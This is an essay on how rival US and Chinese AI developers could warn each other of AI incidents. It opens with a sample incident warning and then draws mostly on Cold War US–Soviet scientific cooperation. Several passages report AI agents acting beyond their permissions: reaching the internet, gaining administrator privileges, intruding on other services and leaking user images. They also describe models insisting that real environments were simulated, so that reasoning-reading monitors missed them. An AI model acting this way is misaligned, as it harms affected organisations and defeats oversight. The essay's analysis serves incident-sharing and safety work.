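> Today, between 09:10 and 11:40 Beijing time, an AI agent that my company was testing got into the control system of a port near Shanghai. Nobody here chose the port. We had left the test connected to the internet by mistake. We have shut the agent down. We have checked only some of our records, which show that it read files, and we have found no sign that it changed any settings. It connected from the two addresses below. If the port's staff see activity from anywhere else, or after noon, please don't assume that it is ours. Please ask the port's security staff to keep their logs and to call our security desk, which can tell them what to repair. I will write again at noon tomorrow, Beijing time, even if we have learned nothing new.

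The message gives the incident, the affected system, how to recognise the intrusion and what the engineers already know about the cause. It leaves out the model's name, its other abilities, its training and the weakness it used. The port needs to know about the weakness, but the colleague in Shanghai doesn't and may have to forward the message to several offices. American secrecy rules may forbid the engineer to send even this much, and Chinese officials may not believe it.

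OpenAI's email to Services Australia had some of the same strengths. It described the flaw in general terms, listed what the model had read, said OpenAI had no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. But it called the matter a "security vulnerability", and the agency's cybersecurity chief told colleagues that his staff were looking into a potential vulnerability. The sample opens with the intrusion because a busy reader could otherwise mistake an admission for a routine bug report.

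The promise to write again at a fixed time has a similar purpose. Silence after an admission could make Chinese officials think that the American government had stepped in, or that the first message was a trick. The line about activity from other addresses protects the engineer, who can answer only for the company's own agent. It could also keep the port's staff from ignoring a real attack that happened to come the same day.

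### Agreeing on the signs beforehand

Warnings could be shorter and quicker if the two sides had already agreed on which signs matter. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has developed a method for this called Indications & Warning for loss of control. Loss of control here means an AI system has become too autonomous and capable for people to reliably oversee and correct. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe presenting their work, including this method, at forums in Shanghai and Beijing in April.

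The approach comes from intelligence work. Analysts who fear an invasion decide in advance what they would expect to see before one, such as field hospitals moving towards a border, and then watch for it. AI engineers would likewise decide which behaviour in a system would worry them before anyone has a reason to explain it away.

OpenAI's timeline suggests what a list of warning signs for AI might include. Agents that were meant to work alone left notes for each other, reached the internet without permission and obtained administrator privileges, and then a system they were using broke down. All of this had happened by 4 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face. Any one of these events might have had a harmless explanation, as an outage usually does, but together they would have justified a call to other developers. A shared list would also let an engineer report that a familiar sign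 had appeared without describing the model that showed it.

### What engineers cannot see

An engineer sees only one company's logs. Hugging Face's staff could reconstruct more than 17,000 actions by the agents without knowing where the agents came from. OpenAI had the agents' own records but took more than a week to connect them with the break-in. Independent evaluators may be better placed to spot a pattern. METR, an American evaluator of AI models, has examined the OpenAI incident with Redwood Research, another safety group, and has an agreement to investigate Anthropic's cases. Its researchers could notice something common to both companies that neither's staff could see, although they would have learned much of it in confidence.

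Automated monitoring can still miss dangerous behaviour. When Anthropic tested newer monitors on the records of its incidents, those that read a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the booby-trapped package, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. Monitors designed to block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Whether engineers notice an incident they could warn a rival about therefore depends on which monitor they use.

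Even an engineer who sees the right logs may misread them for weeks. In July Anthropic thought that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned, meaning that they behaved in ways the company did not intend. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers reran the package case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A Chinese developer who heard the July explanation would have checked its network settings and perhaps stopped there, whereas after hearing the September explanation it would have examined its models.

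The reported scale of an incident can also change. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) described a few cases in which its models had used exposed accounts on other services. Two months later it was still working out the full extent of its agents' activity, and it disclosed that they had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). By early October it had alerted more than 100 organisations and was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). These figures aren't directly comparable, because the July update covered only the exposed accounts, but a rival who had relied on that update would have had good reason to feel misled.

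Early messages should therefore stick to what happened, where and when, and mark any explanation as provisional. Reassurances need the same care, because an honest report that "we found nothing else" can be wrong. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed the January incident.

Waiting for certainty would defeat the purpose of a warning, but sending every suspicion would be worse. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records, a first scan flagged 9.2 million as showing signs of internet access. A closer review found the four incidents already known and nothing else as serious. That is about 2.3 million flagged records for each serious incident. The first scan was deliberately broad, so the ratio exaggerates how often a careful engineer would be wrong, but it shows how much ordinary activity resembles the beginning of an accident.

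False alarms also do more harm between rivals than between friends. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its search, because it had already found worrying records of its own. If a Chinese company did the same because of an American's warning and found nothing, it would have lost working time to a competitor. Its managers might reasonably wonder whether the American had called to slow them down.

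## How American and Russian weapons laboratories came to trust each other

A Chinese manager who gets a warning from an American competitor may well suspect a trick. American and Soviet nuclear weapons scientists had more reason to be suspicious, because each group had spent its career designing bombs to use against the other's country. Yet in the 1990s American scientists helped install alarms around Russian bomb material, and later around Russian warheads. The two groups took about ten years to build the trust this required, and they needed their governments' permission at almost every stage.

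### Measuring each other's bombs

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, or 150,000 tons of TNT. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ratified it by 1988, because they disagreed about how to check the size of a test. Soviet officials wanted to rely on seismometers, which can detect a test from thousands of miles away. American officials thought that seismic estimates could be wrong by as much as 100%, and preferred to lower a cable into a hole a few yards from the bomb. The blast destroys the cable from the bottom up, and scientists can calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortens. But this method required foreign technicians to work right beside a secret weapon.

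In 1987 the governments sent senior weapons scientists to Geneva to help their diplomats, and the two sides agreed to try both methods on real explosions. The foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, signed the agreement for this Joint Verification Experiment in May 1988, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The first test took place in Nevada that August, and the second in September at Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

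Forty-five Soviet staff worked on the Nevada test, which cost $25 million, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* (1988). Each government gave the other data on five of its past explosions and let it take rock samples from its test site, but kept its bomb designs secret. The agreement filled 105 pages. In Nevada, an orange fence surrounded the Soviet trailers, and signs near the measuring cables warned that guards could use deadly force. Troy Wade, an American energy official involved in the negotiations, recalled in the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004) that both delegations included intelligence agents.

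In July 1988 Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock in crates that three departing Americans had packed. It looked like spying and could have ended the project, but the agreement allowed inspectors to search belongings, so both governments had a procedure to follow. The State Department called it a misunderstanding and kept the three Americans at home. The Nevada test went ahead a month later.

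The experiment helped the two countries ratify the treaty in 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought its main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos laboratory, remembers a Soviet scientist at a steakhouse after the test who seemed unimpressed by the measurements and told him that the two sides should be doing science together instead (Phippen's interview with Hecker, *Doomed to Cooperate*, 2020).

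### The directors' visits and the first experiments

The Soviet scientists pushed harder for contact than the Americans did. For decades, secrecy had kept them from meeting foreigners who worked on the same problems, and in 1989 and 1990 they sent the American laboratories a series of proposals. Alla Kassianova describes this period in a memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars. In 1990 Mikhailov, by then a deputy minister, arranged for Americans visiting Moscow to make an "impromptu" side trip to the weapons laboratory in Sarov, a city left off Soviet maps.

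Hecker did not get approval for an exchange of visits until December 1991. He persuaded the energy secretary, James Watkins, by arguing that Soviet scientists who had peaceful work with Americans would be less likely to sell their skills to countries that wanted a bomb. The Soviet Union dissolved about three weeks later. Bunn (2016), reviewing *Doomed to Cooperate*, a two-volume history that Hecker edited, says it was "sheer historical luck" that the scientists had met before the collapse. In February 1992 the heads of the two main Russian weapons laboratories visited Los Alamos and Livermore, and the American directors then went to Sarov and Snezhinsk.

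The scientists drew up a list of joint projects, including protecting nuclear material. Hecker took it to Washington, where the main answer was "No way". Watkins allowed only basic science, because diplomats were already negotiating about nuclear security. *Striking a Balance* (Talmadge 2005), a Nonproliferation Review study based partly on interviews with participants, recounts that his department gave permission but no money. The laboratory directors paid for the early work from their discretionary budgets, according to the article's notes.

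The first contract, in October 1992, covered experiments with very strong magnetic fields and with pulsed power, which releases stored energy in a very short burst. Los Alamos and Sarov ran the first joint experiments in 1993 and continued them for fifteen years. Together they produced more than 400 papers and conference presentations, according to *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (Roth, 2016). The subject suited both sides because the scientists needed each other's equipment and could publish the results without describing a weapon.

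These visits also let each side judge the other's competence. The Americans had expected to be far ahead in computer modelling, since their machines were perhaps a thousand times more powerful. But the Russians showed them three-dimensional implosion calculations that Hecker called exquisite. When he asked how they had done it, they told him that the big computers had made Americans lazy.

Neither group seems to have found it hard to keep its secrets. Several participants from both countries told Kassianova, in almost the same words, "We always knew where the boundary was." They had spent their careers under strict classification rules and could talk freely about magnetic fields because they knew exactly which neighbouring subjects to avoid.

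### Guarding the bomb material

The Soviet Union had protected its plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials that can fuel a bomb, mainly by watching the people who handled them. After the collapse the secret police watched less closely, and some workers went unpaid for months. In 1992 a worker at the Luch plant near Moscow stole 1.5 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, a little at a time, and nobody noticed. In 1994 police found several kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a parked car in Prague. Bunn, who worked on the problem at the White House, lists these cases in his chapter of Bidgood and Potter's *End of an Era* (2021).

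The two governments had already begun to negotiate. A 1991 American law, known as Nunn-Lugar after its two Senate sponsors, let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million of its budget on securing Soviet weapons, and about $10 million of that went to protecting nuclear material. In September 1993, after almost two years of talks, the governments agreed to improve security at a civilian plant, on a production line that handled low-enriched uranium, which is no use for a bomb. The agreement did not cover the thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the same plant.

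In April 1994 Charles Curtis, a new under-secretary of energy, told Hecker he would find the money for the laboratories to try. The Russian scientists got Mikhailov's approval after a weekend of telephone calls, and within six weeks Hecker was in Sarov to sign contracts. An American who was there remembered the Russian director pausing as he picked up his pen, and imagined him thinking, "I'm taking a hell of a risk here."

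By the end of the year the scientists had nearly finished a model system at Building 116 of the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, where enough uranium for a bomb was kept behind a fence overgrown with weeds. Half the equipment was Russian, and the two teams had written the plan together in both languages. The laboratories' early work cost less than $2 million. The work impressed Mikhailov, who showed the results to hundreds of officials, and Russian sites began asking to join.

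Talmadge compares the sites where the laboratories worked with the sites where the governments' own programme worked. She rates each site's significance by how much bomb material it held, and the counts below come from her ratings.

| Sites where work began, 1994–97 | Run by laboratories | Run by governments |
|---|---|---|
| High significance | 5 | 1 |
| Moderate significance | 4 | 7 |
| Low significance | 0 | 9 |
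| Total | 9 | 17 |

The table somewhat exaggerates the laboratories' advantage, because the governments' programme dealt mainly with civilian sites, which tend to hold less material. Even so, American negotiators had failed for two years to reach bomb material, and the laboratories reached it within months.

American and Russian weapons scientists came to trust each other partly by accepting less access than officials wanted. Russian law kept Americans out of the most sensitive buildings, so the scientists agreed on "assurances", such as photographs, videotape and signed reports showing that Russian staff had installed the equipment. The Defense Department later used a similar method at warhead stores. An American handed a Russian officer a unique object, and the officer included it in photographs of the equipment to prove where and when he had taken them. The Russian scientists also brought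 officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, into the early discussions. Hecker told Talmadge that this made the service less likely to block a project later.

The navy's programme went furthest. In 1995 the Russian navy asked the Kurchatov Institute, which designed its reactors, to help it get American assistance. Four American experts ran the work, and the Russians insisted on keeping the same people throughout. In September 1998 their leader, Byron Gardner, met Admiral Nikolai Yurasov in a Moscow bar and, without asking permission, suggested that they protect the navy's warheads too. Yurasov thought the idea too sensitive for an ordinary message, so he said he would ask the navy's commander and then email only "da" or "nyet". The answer was "da", and Gardner had to explain to his own department what he had offered. Roth reports that Gardner's team promised not to tell even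 colleagues at the laboratories what they were doing.

By 2001 the Americans had started work at every naval site that stored this kind of fuel and at 41 of the 42 that stored warheads. From 1996 to 1999 the programme received less than a tenth of the nearly half a billion dollars the United States spent on securing nuclear material.

### Talking about warhead accidents

Warheads were the hardest subject to share information about, because fully explaining how one could go wrong would also reveal how it worked. Russia was bringing thousands of them home from the other former Soviet republics to take apart, and dismantling is the most dangerous stage in a warhead's life cycle. In November 1991 Mikhailov asked Washington for help with their safety, and a year later Rady Ilkaev of the Sarov laboratory proposed that American and Russian experts consult each other directly, without discussing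 anything classified.

The governments let the laboratories hold four meetings on these terms between October 1993 and March 1994, while diplomats prepared a formal agreement. *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes the results. At a planning meeting, a Russian asked what to do "when you can no longer count on people", a question he would hardly have asked an American official. The agreement took effect in June 1995, and in March 1996 President Clinton authorised the three American weapons laboratories to work with three Russian ones.

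The American and Russian laboratories completed more than 100 joint projects. At one meeting the Americans described how they used an industrial solvent to remove explosives stuck to metal parts, instead of scraping them off, and a Russian stood up and called it a gift. The fire departments of Los Alamos and Sarov also visited each other. Both laboratories later faced serious wildfires, including one in 2000 that burned 30% of Los Alamos's land. The exchange helped people prepare for such emergencies, but it did not set up a way to report them.

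The agreement lapsed in 2005 when, according to Kassianova, Russia chose not to extend it. CISAC reports that Washington had added legal conditions and wanted to talk about arms control, while Moscow was becoming less willing to have American technical staff at its sites. Bunn blames an American demand that Russia accept liability for anything that went wrong, even deliberate sabotage by Americans.

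### When officials took over

American spending on the security of nuclear material in Russia rose from $2 million in fiscal year 1994 to more than $100 million in 1997, and officials at the Department of Energy had to answer to Congress for it. They had some valid complaints about the scientists' methods. At one Russian site, experts from three American laboratories had recommended four different computer systems for tracking material. In 1997, after several of the laboratories' supporters had left the government, officials merged the two programmes and took charge.

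US Department of Energy officials wrote standards for every site without consulting the Russians, and cancelled or froze some agreed projects that did not meet them. In 1999 they refused to sign new contracts at the six most sensitive sites unless Americans could inspect the work in person, although the department had promised in writing to accept assurances at some of these sites. Russian scientists who had defended the Americans as reliable partners now looked foolish in front of their security service. Viktor Mikhailov, the atomic energy minister, had resigned in 1998. That same year Vladimir Putin became head of the FSB, which began placing more of its former officers in the ministry.

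Talmadge argues that the cooperation faltered mainly because bureaucrats in both countries had gained too much control. She thinks officials should set goals, find money and defend the work politically, while scientists plan and run individual projects. The scientists had started with some of the hardest sites, so she rejects the idea that cooperation faltered because the easy tasks were finished. She also points to the navy's programme, which officials mostly left alone and which kept going through the same political troubles.

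The navy comparison is useful, but the programme also differed in that it was small, a powerful senator's staff defended it, and the Russian navy had asked for it. Talmadge concedes that the limited public information about the programme makes her explanation somewhat speculative.

She expected the remaining work to take another 13 years at the pace of the time. Just after her study appeared, in February 2005, Presidents Bush and Putin set a deadline of the end of 2008, and the two countries largely met it at the sites they had initially agreed on. Control from the very top worked in this case, which complicates the account further. Bunn concludes that presidents and working scientists can both get things moving, while officials in the middle rarely can. A middle-ranking official who agrees to something risky may lose a career over it, but can always blame a delay on the other country.

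The presidents' list still left out the four plants where Russia assembled and dismantled warheads. The scientists had won an agreement on those plants in 1997–98, but the Americans never got it back. So Talmadge seems right about the most sensitive sites, where personal trust was hardest to replace.

As Russia grew richer, its officials saw less reason to allow American visits that brought no money, and some called them "nuclear tourism". In 2013 Russia let the main agreement expire. After it annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States stopped cooperating on nuclear energy and Russia suspended most of the work on nuclear security. The two countries' weapons scientists still respected each other, but Hecker writes in the epilogue to *Doomed to Cooperate* that both governments refused to authorise meetings between them and would not let them attend each other's conferences. Two former Russian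 laboratory directors had to withdraw from editing the book with him.

### The disasters that did not happen

Hecker's epilogue also contains the strongest claim for the laboratories' work, that none of the West's fears about the Russian nuclear complex came true. He writes that there was no serious accident, nobody stole or sold a warhead, there was "only minimal loss" of material, and few scientists took their knowledge abroad.

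Part of Hecker's claim is hard to check. The worker at Luch stole uranium undetected for months, and many sites had no instruments at the doors and kept poor records of what they held. If a thief had taken a few kilograms in 1993 and kept quiet, the owners might never have known. The claim is more convincing for warheads, because a missing one would have been easier to notice in an inventory.

The laboratories' first security system was not working until the end of 1994, so Russia's material had almost no American protection for three years, when the chaos was perhaps at its worst. Talmadge found that by 2005, after 13 years and more than a billion dollars, the two countries had adequately secured less than half of the vulnerable material in the former Soviet Union. The rest had lacked adequate protection all that time without a known catastrophe, so something other than the joint work must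 have helped a great deal.

In *Nuclear cooperation essential* (2016), Hecker largely credits the "dedication, professionalism and patriotism" of Russian nuclear workers, and then American government programmes, private organisations and the laboratories. He told Phippen that the feared flight of scientists never happened because they were patriotic and put up with terrible economic conditions. Even so, during the financial crisis of 1998–99, guards at some sites left their posts to look for food in the forest, and some sites lost the electricity for their alarms because they had not paid the bill.

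American money paid for most of the fences, detectors and containers, and for emergency supplies such as winter uniforms for guards. But the available money achieved little in 1992 and 1993, because negotiators could not agree on where to spend it. The laboratories turned it into protection quickly at some of the sites that held the most nuclear material. By 2004 the joint work had modernised security at more than 25 facilities, according to the National Research Council's *Overcoming Impediments to U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004). Nobody knows how many thefts this prevented.

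Luck probably had a share too, as events at Semipalatinsk suggest.

### A slow warning from Kazakhstan

When Soviet scientists and soldiers left Semipalatinsk, they abandoned enough plutonium in tunnels and boreholes for dozens of bombs. Local people, many of them hungry and out of work, went into the tunnels to strip out copper and rails. Harrell and Hoffman report in *Plutonium Mountain* (2013) that scavengers twice broke into containers the Soviets had used for nuclear experiments, though nothing suggests that they took any plutonium.

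In 1995 Kazakh scientists told visitors from Los Alamos that recoverable plutonium was probably still at the Semipalatinsk test site, and one of the visitors wrote a memo calling for urgent action. Hecker did not visit until 1998, when he found kilometre-long trenches that only people with heavy machinery could have dug. But only the Russians knew which experiments had taken place where, and sharing that information might reveal something about their weapons.

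Hecker took photographs of the trenches to Russia, where Ilkaev introduced him to two scientists who had worked at the site. One of them knew the whole story but did not tell it all at once, according to the Pulitzer Center. Hecker then told officials in Washington that the plutonium might be enough for a dozen weapons or more. In June 1999 the Russians disclosed more plutonium in boreholes elsewhere on the site, and in the mid-2000s they mentioned another 100 kilograms or so in even more sensitive forms. Workers finished sealing off the plutonium in 2012, 17 years after the Kazakhs' warning, at a cost of $150 million.

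This is the closest the laboratory contacts came to carrying a warning. The information did get through, and Bunn thinks the Russians would have been highly unlikely to help if they had not already known and trusted Hecker. But nobody treated it as an emergency, and even trusted colleagues released the facts in instalments over several years. Information passed that slowly between the California engineer in the port case and the friend in Shanghai would be useless in a crisis. Harrell and Hoffman call the informal approach "effective, but slow". Johnson's SciDev.Net article quotes Harrell's view that trust between rival states' scientists is important "but not sufficient".

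A warning between governments travelled much faster. In early 2005 American officials showed Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, satellite photographs of weak spots at Russian warhead stores, including trees that had fallen across fences. He had just publicly denied that Russia had lost a single gram of weapons material. Back in Moscow he asked the general in charge of the warheads, who confirmed some of the problems. The two presidents made their agreement that February. The Americans had photographic evidence, and Ivanov could take it straight to someone with the authority to check.

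The laboratories' contacts mostly made warnings possible. People learned whom to ask and how much a colleague could say, and the laboratories developed ways to prove a fact without opening a secret building. I know of no case in which one laboratory telephoned another to say that something was going wrong that day.

### What AI developers have and lack

People usually first mention Russia's weakness, a condition China does not share. That weakness explains why Russia let Americans into its nuclear sites, and why it stopped when it could pay its own way. But the Joint Verification Experiment took place in 1988, when the Soviet Union was still a superpower, and it depended on both governments having a problem they could not solve without technical people. The AI incident channel presents a similar problem, because the United States and China have not agreed on how to check each other's explanations.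 A joint trial using an invented intrusion, without either side's real models, would be more realistic than copying the inspections of the 1990s.

American and Russian scientists also both feared thieves, terrorists and another accident like the one at the Chernobyl reactor in 1986. The partial equivalents for AI developers are systems that escape their makers' control and criminals who get hold of powerful models. But much of each government's fear about AI concerns the other government. Companies on both sides are also competing for the same customers, whereas the weapons laboratories had no sales to lose by helping each other.

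Professional respect should come more easily to AI engineers. The Russian scientists had to show Hecker their calculations before he knew how good they were, whereas American and Chinese AI researchers already read each other's papers and use each other's published models. But that familiarity also leaves AI researchers with less of the pent-up curiosity that drove the Russians to keep proposing projects. AI researchers also lack the weapons scientists' long training in secrecy. An engineer at an AI company may not know which details are safe to share, because a government can decide that a previously harmless detail about a test is sensitive.

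The most obvious thing AI experts lack is political cover. An engineer who called Shanghai today would have no senior official to take responsibility for the call. Mikhailov protected the laboratories' work in Moscow, and Watkins and then Curtis protected it in Washington. The work suffered within a year or two of Curtis and Mikhailov leaving. The new official dialogue could lead to similar protection, but the proposed alert system leaves out private companies.

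AI experts meet at conferences and in private dialogues, but the nuclear scientists spent weeks at a time working on the same equipment and went back to the same sites for years. The navy's experience is a reason to keep inviting the same people rather than rotate participants. It is also a reason to choose two or three people for each side, in case one changes jobs, and to tell the security services about them early.

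## How scientists' private talks reached governments

In the port case, the engineer's colleague in Shanghai could believe everything the engineer said and still fail to reach the official reading the port's report. Some Cold War scientists became good at telling ministers and legislators what they had learned from a rival's scientists, and a few of those conversations probably affected treaties. But the scientists usually had months to do this, and historians still disagree about how much difference they made.

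### Pugwash and the Moscow meeting of 1967

In 1957 the Canadian-American businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for a meeting of leading scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union, their allies and non-aligned countries to discuss the danger of nuclear war. The meetings continued under the name Pugwash, after the Canadian village where the first took place. According to Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, American and Soviet scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy at the time. The Soviet government chose its delegates, watched them and hoped they would spread its views. Delegates could lose their place if they contradicted the official line too loudly, but they could not win the Westerners' trust by only repeating it.

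By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both working on anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Several American scientists had concluded that these defences would make everyone less safe. If one side built them, the other could cheaply add enough warheads to get through. In a crisis, defences would also reward whoever fired first, because that side would have to stop only the missiles its enemy had left. Most Soviet scientists were unfamiliar with this argument, and the Soviet military still planned to strike first if an American attack looked imminent.

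The Americans needed more time with the Soviets than a large conference allowed, so in June 1964 a smaller group met off the record for two weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led the Americans and had secured the cooperation of Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)*, the Ford Foundation helped to pay for the group, which its members called the Soviet-American Disarmament Study. Rani reports that the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after extra informal meetings. Von Hippel, in *Arms control physics*, credits Millionshchikov and the physicist Lev Artsimovich with helping to persuade their government.

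Declassified papers about the group's meeting in Moscow in December 1967 are probably the best record of the scientists' dealings with their governments. Millionshchikov had tried to arrange a meeting a year earlier but could not get clearance. He blamed the Vietnam War, so disputes between governments could stop private talks too. In September 1967 a colleague told the Americans that approval had come "from the top", but too late for them to travel. Millionshchikov wanted no publicity for the December meeting because he feared that China would use it in propaganda. These details come from the National Security Council's *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967), an intelligence report with a covering note. The council's staff called the invitation a sign of interest but warned that it "could be a fishing expedition". In an attached comment, the CIA added that some Soviet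 scientists regarded their own military as the main opponent of such talks and thought the military had better access to the premier, Alexei Kosygin.

Officials in Washington briefed the American scientists on 5 December. According to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), written by one of those present, the officials mainly hoped the scientists could persuade the Soviets to begin official arms talks. The United States had proposed these talks some time before but had not been given a date. The officials also wanted to know whether a Soviet defence system near Tallinn was meant to stop missiles. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, preferred the group to have no formal link with the American embassy and suggested finding an interpreter elsewhere.

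The scientists asked whether they could take the Soviets the results of some American seismic research. Kohler thought this was a bad idea and wanted the data to go through official channels first, but he agreed to try to send it before the group left so that they could discuss it in Moscow. If officials already had the facts about an AI incident, the government could likewise send the notice first and engineers could then explain it. This would not help while the AI company still knew more than the government.

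According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, Doty told the Soviets that his group held views on the strategic balance close to the administration's and had good contacts in government, but that its members were speaking as individuals. Jerome Wiesner had been President Kennedy's science adviser. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant, became President Nixon's national security adviser about a year later.

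Some Soviet officials heard the discussions themselves, while American officials had to rely on what the American participants told them after returning home. One of the speakers, Aleksandr Shchukin, was deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons development. Soviet observers also sat silently at the back, some for only part of the time. They included a first deputy defence minister, a general who handled arms control for the General Staff and a KGB colonel, according to the National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow*.

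George Rathjens, an American weapons analyst, told Shchukin that the United States was putting several warheads on each missile because of Soviet defences, and that it was perhaps overreacting. Shchukin disagreed, but he had heard, from someone who wasn't negotiating, how American planners saw the Soviet programme. Wiesner suggested that the participants write to their governments in support of official talks. Those talks began in 1969 and led in 1972 to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites.

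### Seismometers near the Soviet test site

Scientists took less than a year to arrange monitoring of the main Soviet nuclear test site. A 1963 treaty had banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, partly because the two governments could not agree on how to detect cheating. American opponents of a full ban claimed the Soviets could muffle an underground explosion 300-fold by setting it off in a huge cavern, and the Soviets feared that American inspectors would roam their country. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, stopped Soviet tests and hoped the United States would follow. The Reagan administration declined, and its officials asked how anyone could know the Soviets had really stopped.

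Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy, had become a close adviser to Gorbachev after accompanying him to Britain in December 1984. At a conference in Copenhagen in autumn 1985, he proposed that private groups set up their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We do not need anyone's permission to make it." All three writers took part in these events, so they may overrate what the scientists achieved, though they also report the setbacks.

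Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who chaired the Federation of American Scientists, was jet-lagged and missed the point of the speech. Velikhov repeated the idea to him on the bus back to the hotel. When von Hippel visited Moscow the following April, Velikhov greeted him with "You got any ideas?", according to Columbia University's *Frank von Hippel Oral History*, and the two agreed to invite any group that might want to do the monitoring.

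Three groups came in May 1986. An international association of parliamentarians would take part only if both countries stopped testing, which ruled it out. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had brought his chairman, Adrian DeWind, who could commit the organisation immediately. Velikhov talked to his colleagues and sought government approval over the weekend, then signed an agreement with the NRDC. By 9 July American seismologists had landed in Kazakhstan, with about 25 tons of equipment by Cochran's count.

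Gorbachev did not discuss the project with the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, until July. Its hardliners then objected so strongly that he told Velikhov they might not be able to go ahead. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had answered, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." The story may have been embellished in retelling, and it's not clear whose approval Velikhov had obtained in May. But it suggests he got the stations built partly by acting before others could stop him.

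The American and Soviet seismologists set up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site, about 200 kilometres from it. Viktor Mikhailov, whose institute made instruments for Soviet nuclear tests, had attended the May meeting without making his position known. Von Hippel thinks he was there to keep the monitoring from becoming too intrusive.

The seismologists put their permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise, and chose models that could record higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used. An earlier recording from Norway shows why the higher frequencies were useful. On 14 September 1979, instruments there picked up a distant earthquake and a half-kiloton Soviet test within about a minute of each other. The earthquake dominates the trace between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but the explosion stands out as a sharp spike between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz.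 A government that timed a small test to coincide with an earthquake would therefore still risk detection.

The stations had no nuclear tests to record during the Soviet moratorium. To show how sensitive the instruments were, the scientists had ten tons of buried chemical explosives set off at the test site, a blast one-fiftieth the size of the 1979 test. From such blasts, they also learned how well the local rock carried vibrations. American officials were accusing Moscow of breaking the 150-kiloton limit on tests, but many seismologists thought harder rock in Kazakhstan made Soviet explosions look bigger than they were.

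The Reagan administration did not try to stop the project. DeWind's contacts there helped the NRDC get permission to export the seismometers and to put matching stations around the Nevada test site, which Soviet seismologists visited two years later. But the administration did not want a test ban, so better evidence that a ban could be verified made little difference.

Members of Congress were more receptive. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who had attended the Moscow workshop, worked with Representative Edward Markey on a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviets did the same. The House of Representatives passed it in August 1986, about three months after the workshop. The Senate did not agree to a halt until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, and President George H. W. Bush signed the halt into law that October.

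Velikhov also found that visits persuaded people more than papers did. In 1987 he took three members of the US House of Representatives to a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which the American government said broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The visitors could see that the radar was not protected against nearby nuclear explosions and was meant to give early warning of missiles. It still broke the treaty, which allowed such radars only on a country's borders. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation two years later, and his government began to demolish the radar.

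### Did the scientists change Soviet policy?

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, has made the fullest case that scientists' private talks reached governments. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), he follows private networks of scientists and doctors through the Khrushchev, Brezhnev and Gorbachev years, and argues that they influenced the 1963 test ban, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Gorbachev's arms control policy. In a review of the book, Abrams (2001) found the argument powerful and agreed that the scientists' and doctors' professional standing won them a hearing.

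The argument that scientists' private talks helped bring about the missile treaty has four steps. American scientists became worried about missile defences, they convinced influential Soviet scientists, the Soviet scientists told their leaders, and the leaders agreed to limits. The evidence for the second step is fairly solid. In a 1983 letter to the Federation of American Scientists, Velikhov and his Soviet colleagues recalled that American physicists had played key roles in convincing senior Soviet physicists, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*.

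The third link, which a warning about AI would also need, is much harder to prove. Some Soviet scientists knew Brezhnev, Kosygin and members of the commission that decided arms control policy, or had superiors who did. In 1967 a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defences at a Pugwash conference, and Soviet leaders noticed. But Rani, who checked Evangelista's evidence, found very little sign that any scientist appealed to the leaders directly. Soviet records of such advice are scarce, so this doesn't show that nobody did. Kraft (2018), a historian of Pugwash, writes that researchers still know remarkably little about the impact of such groups.

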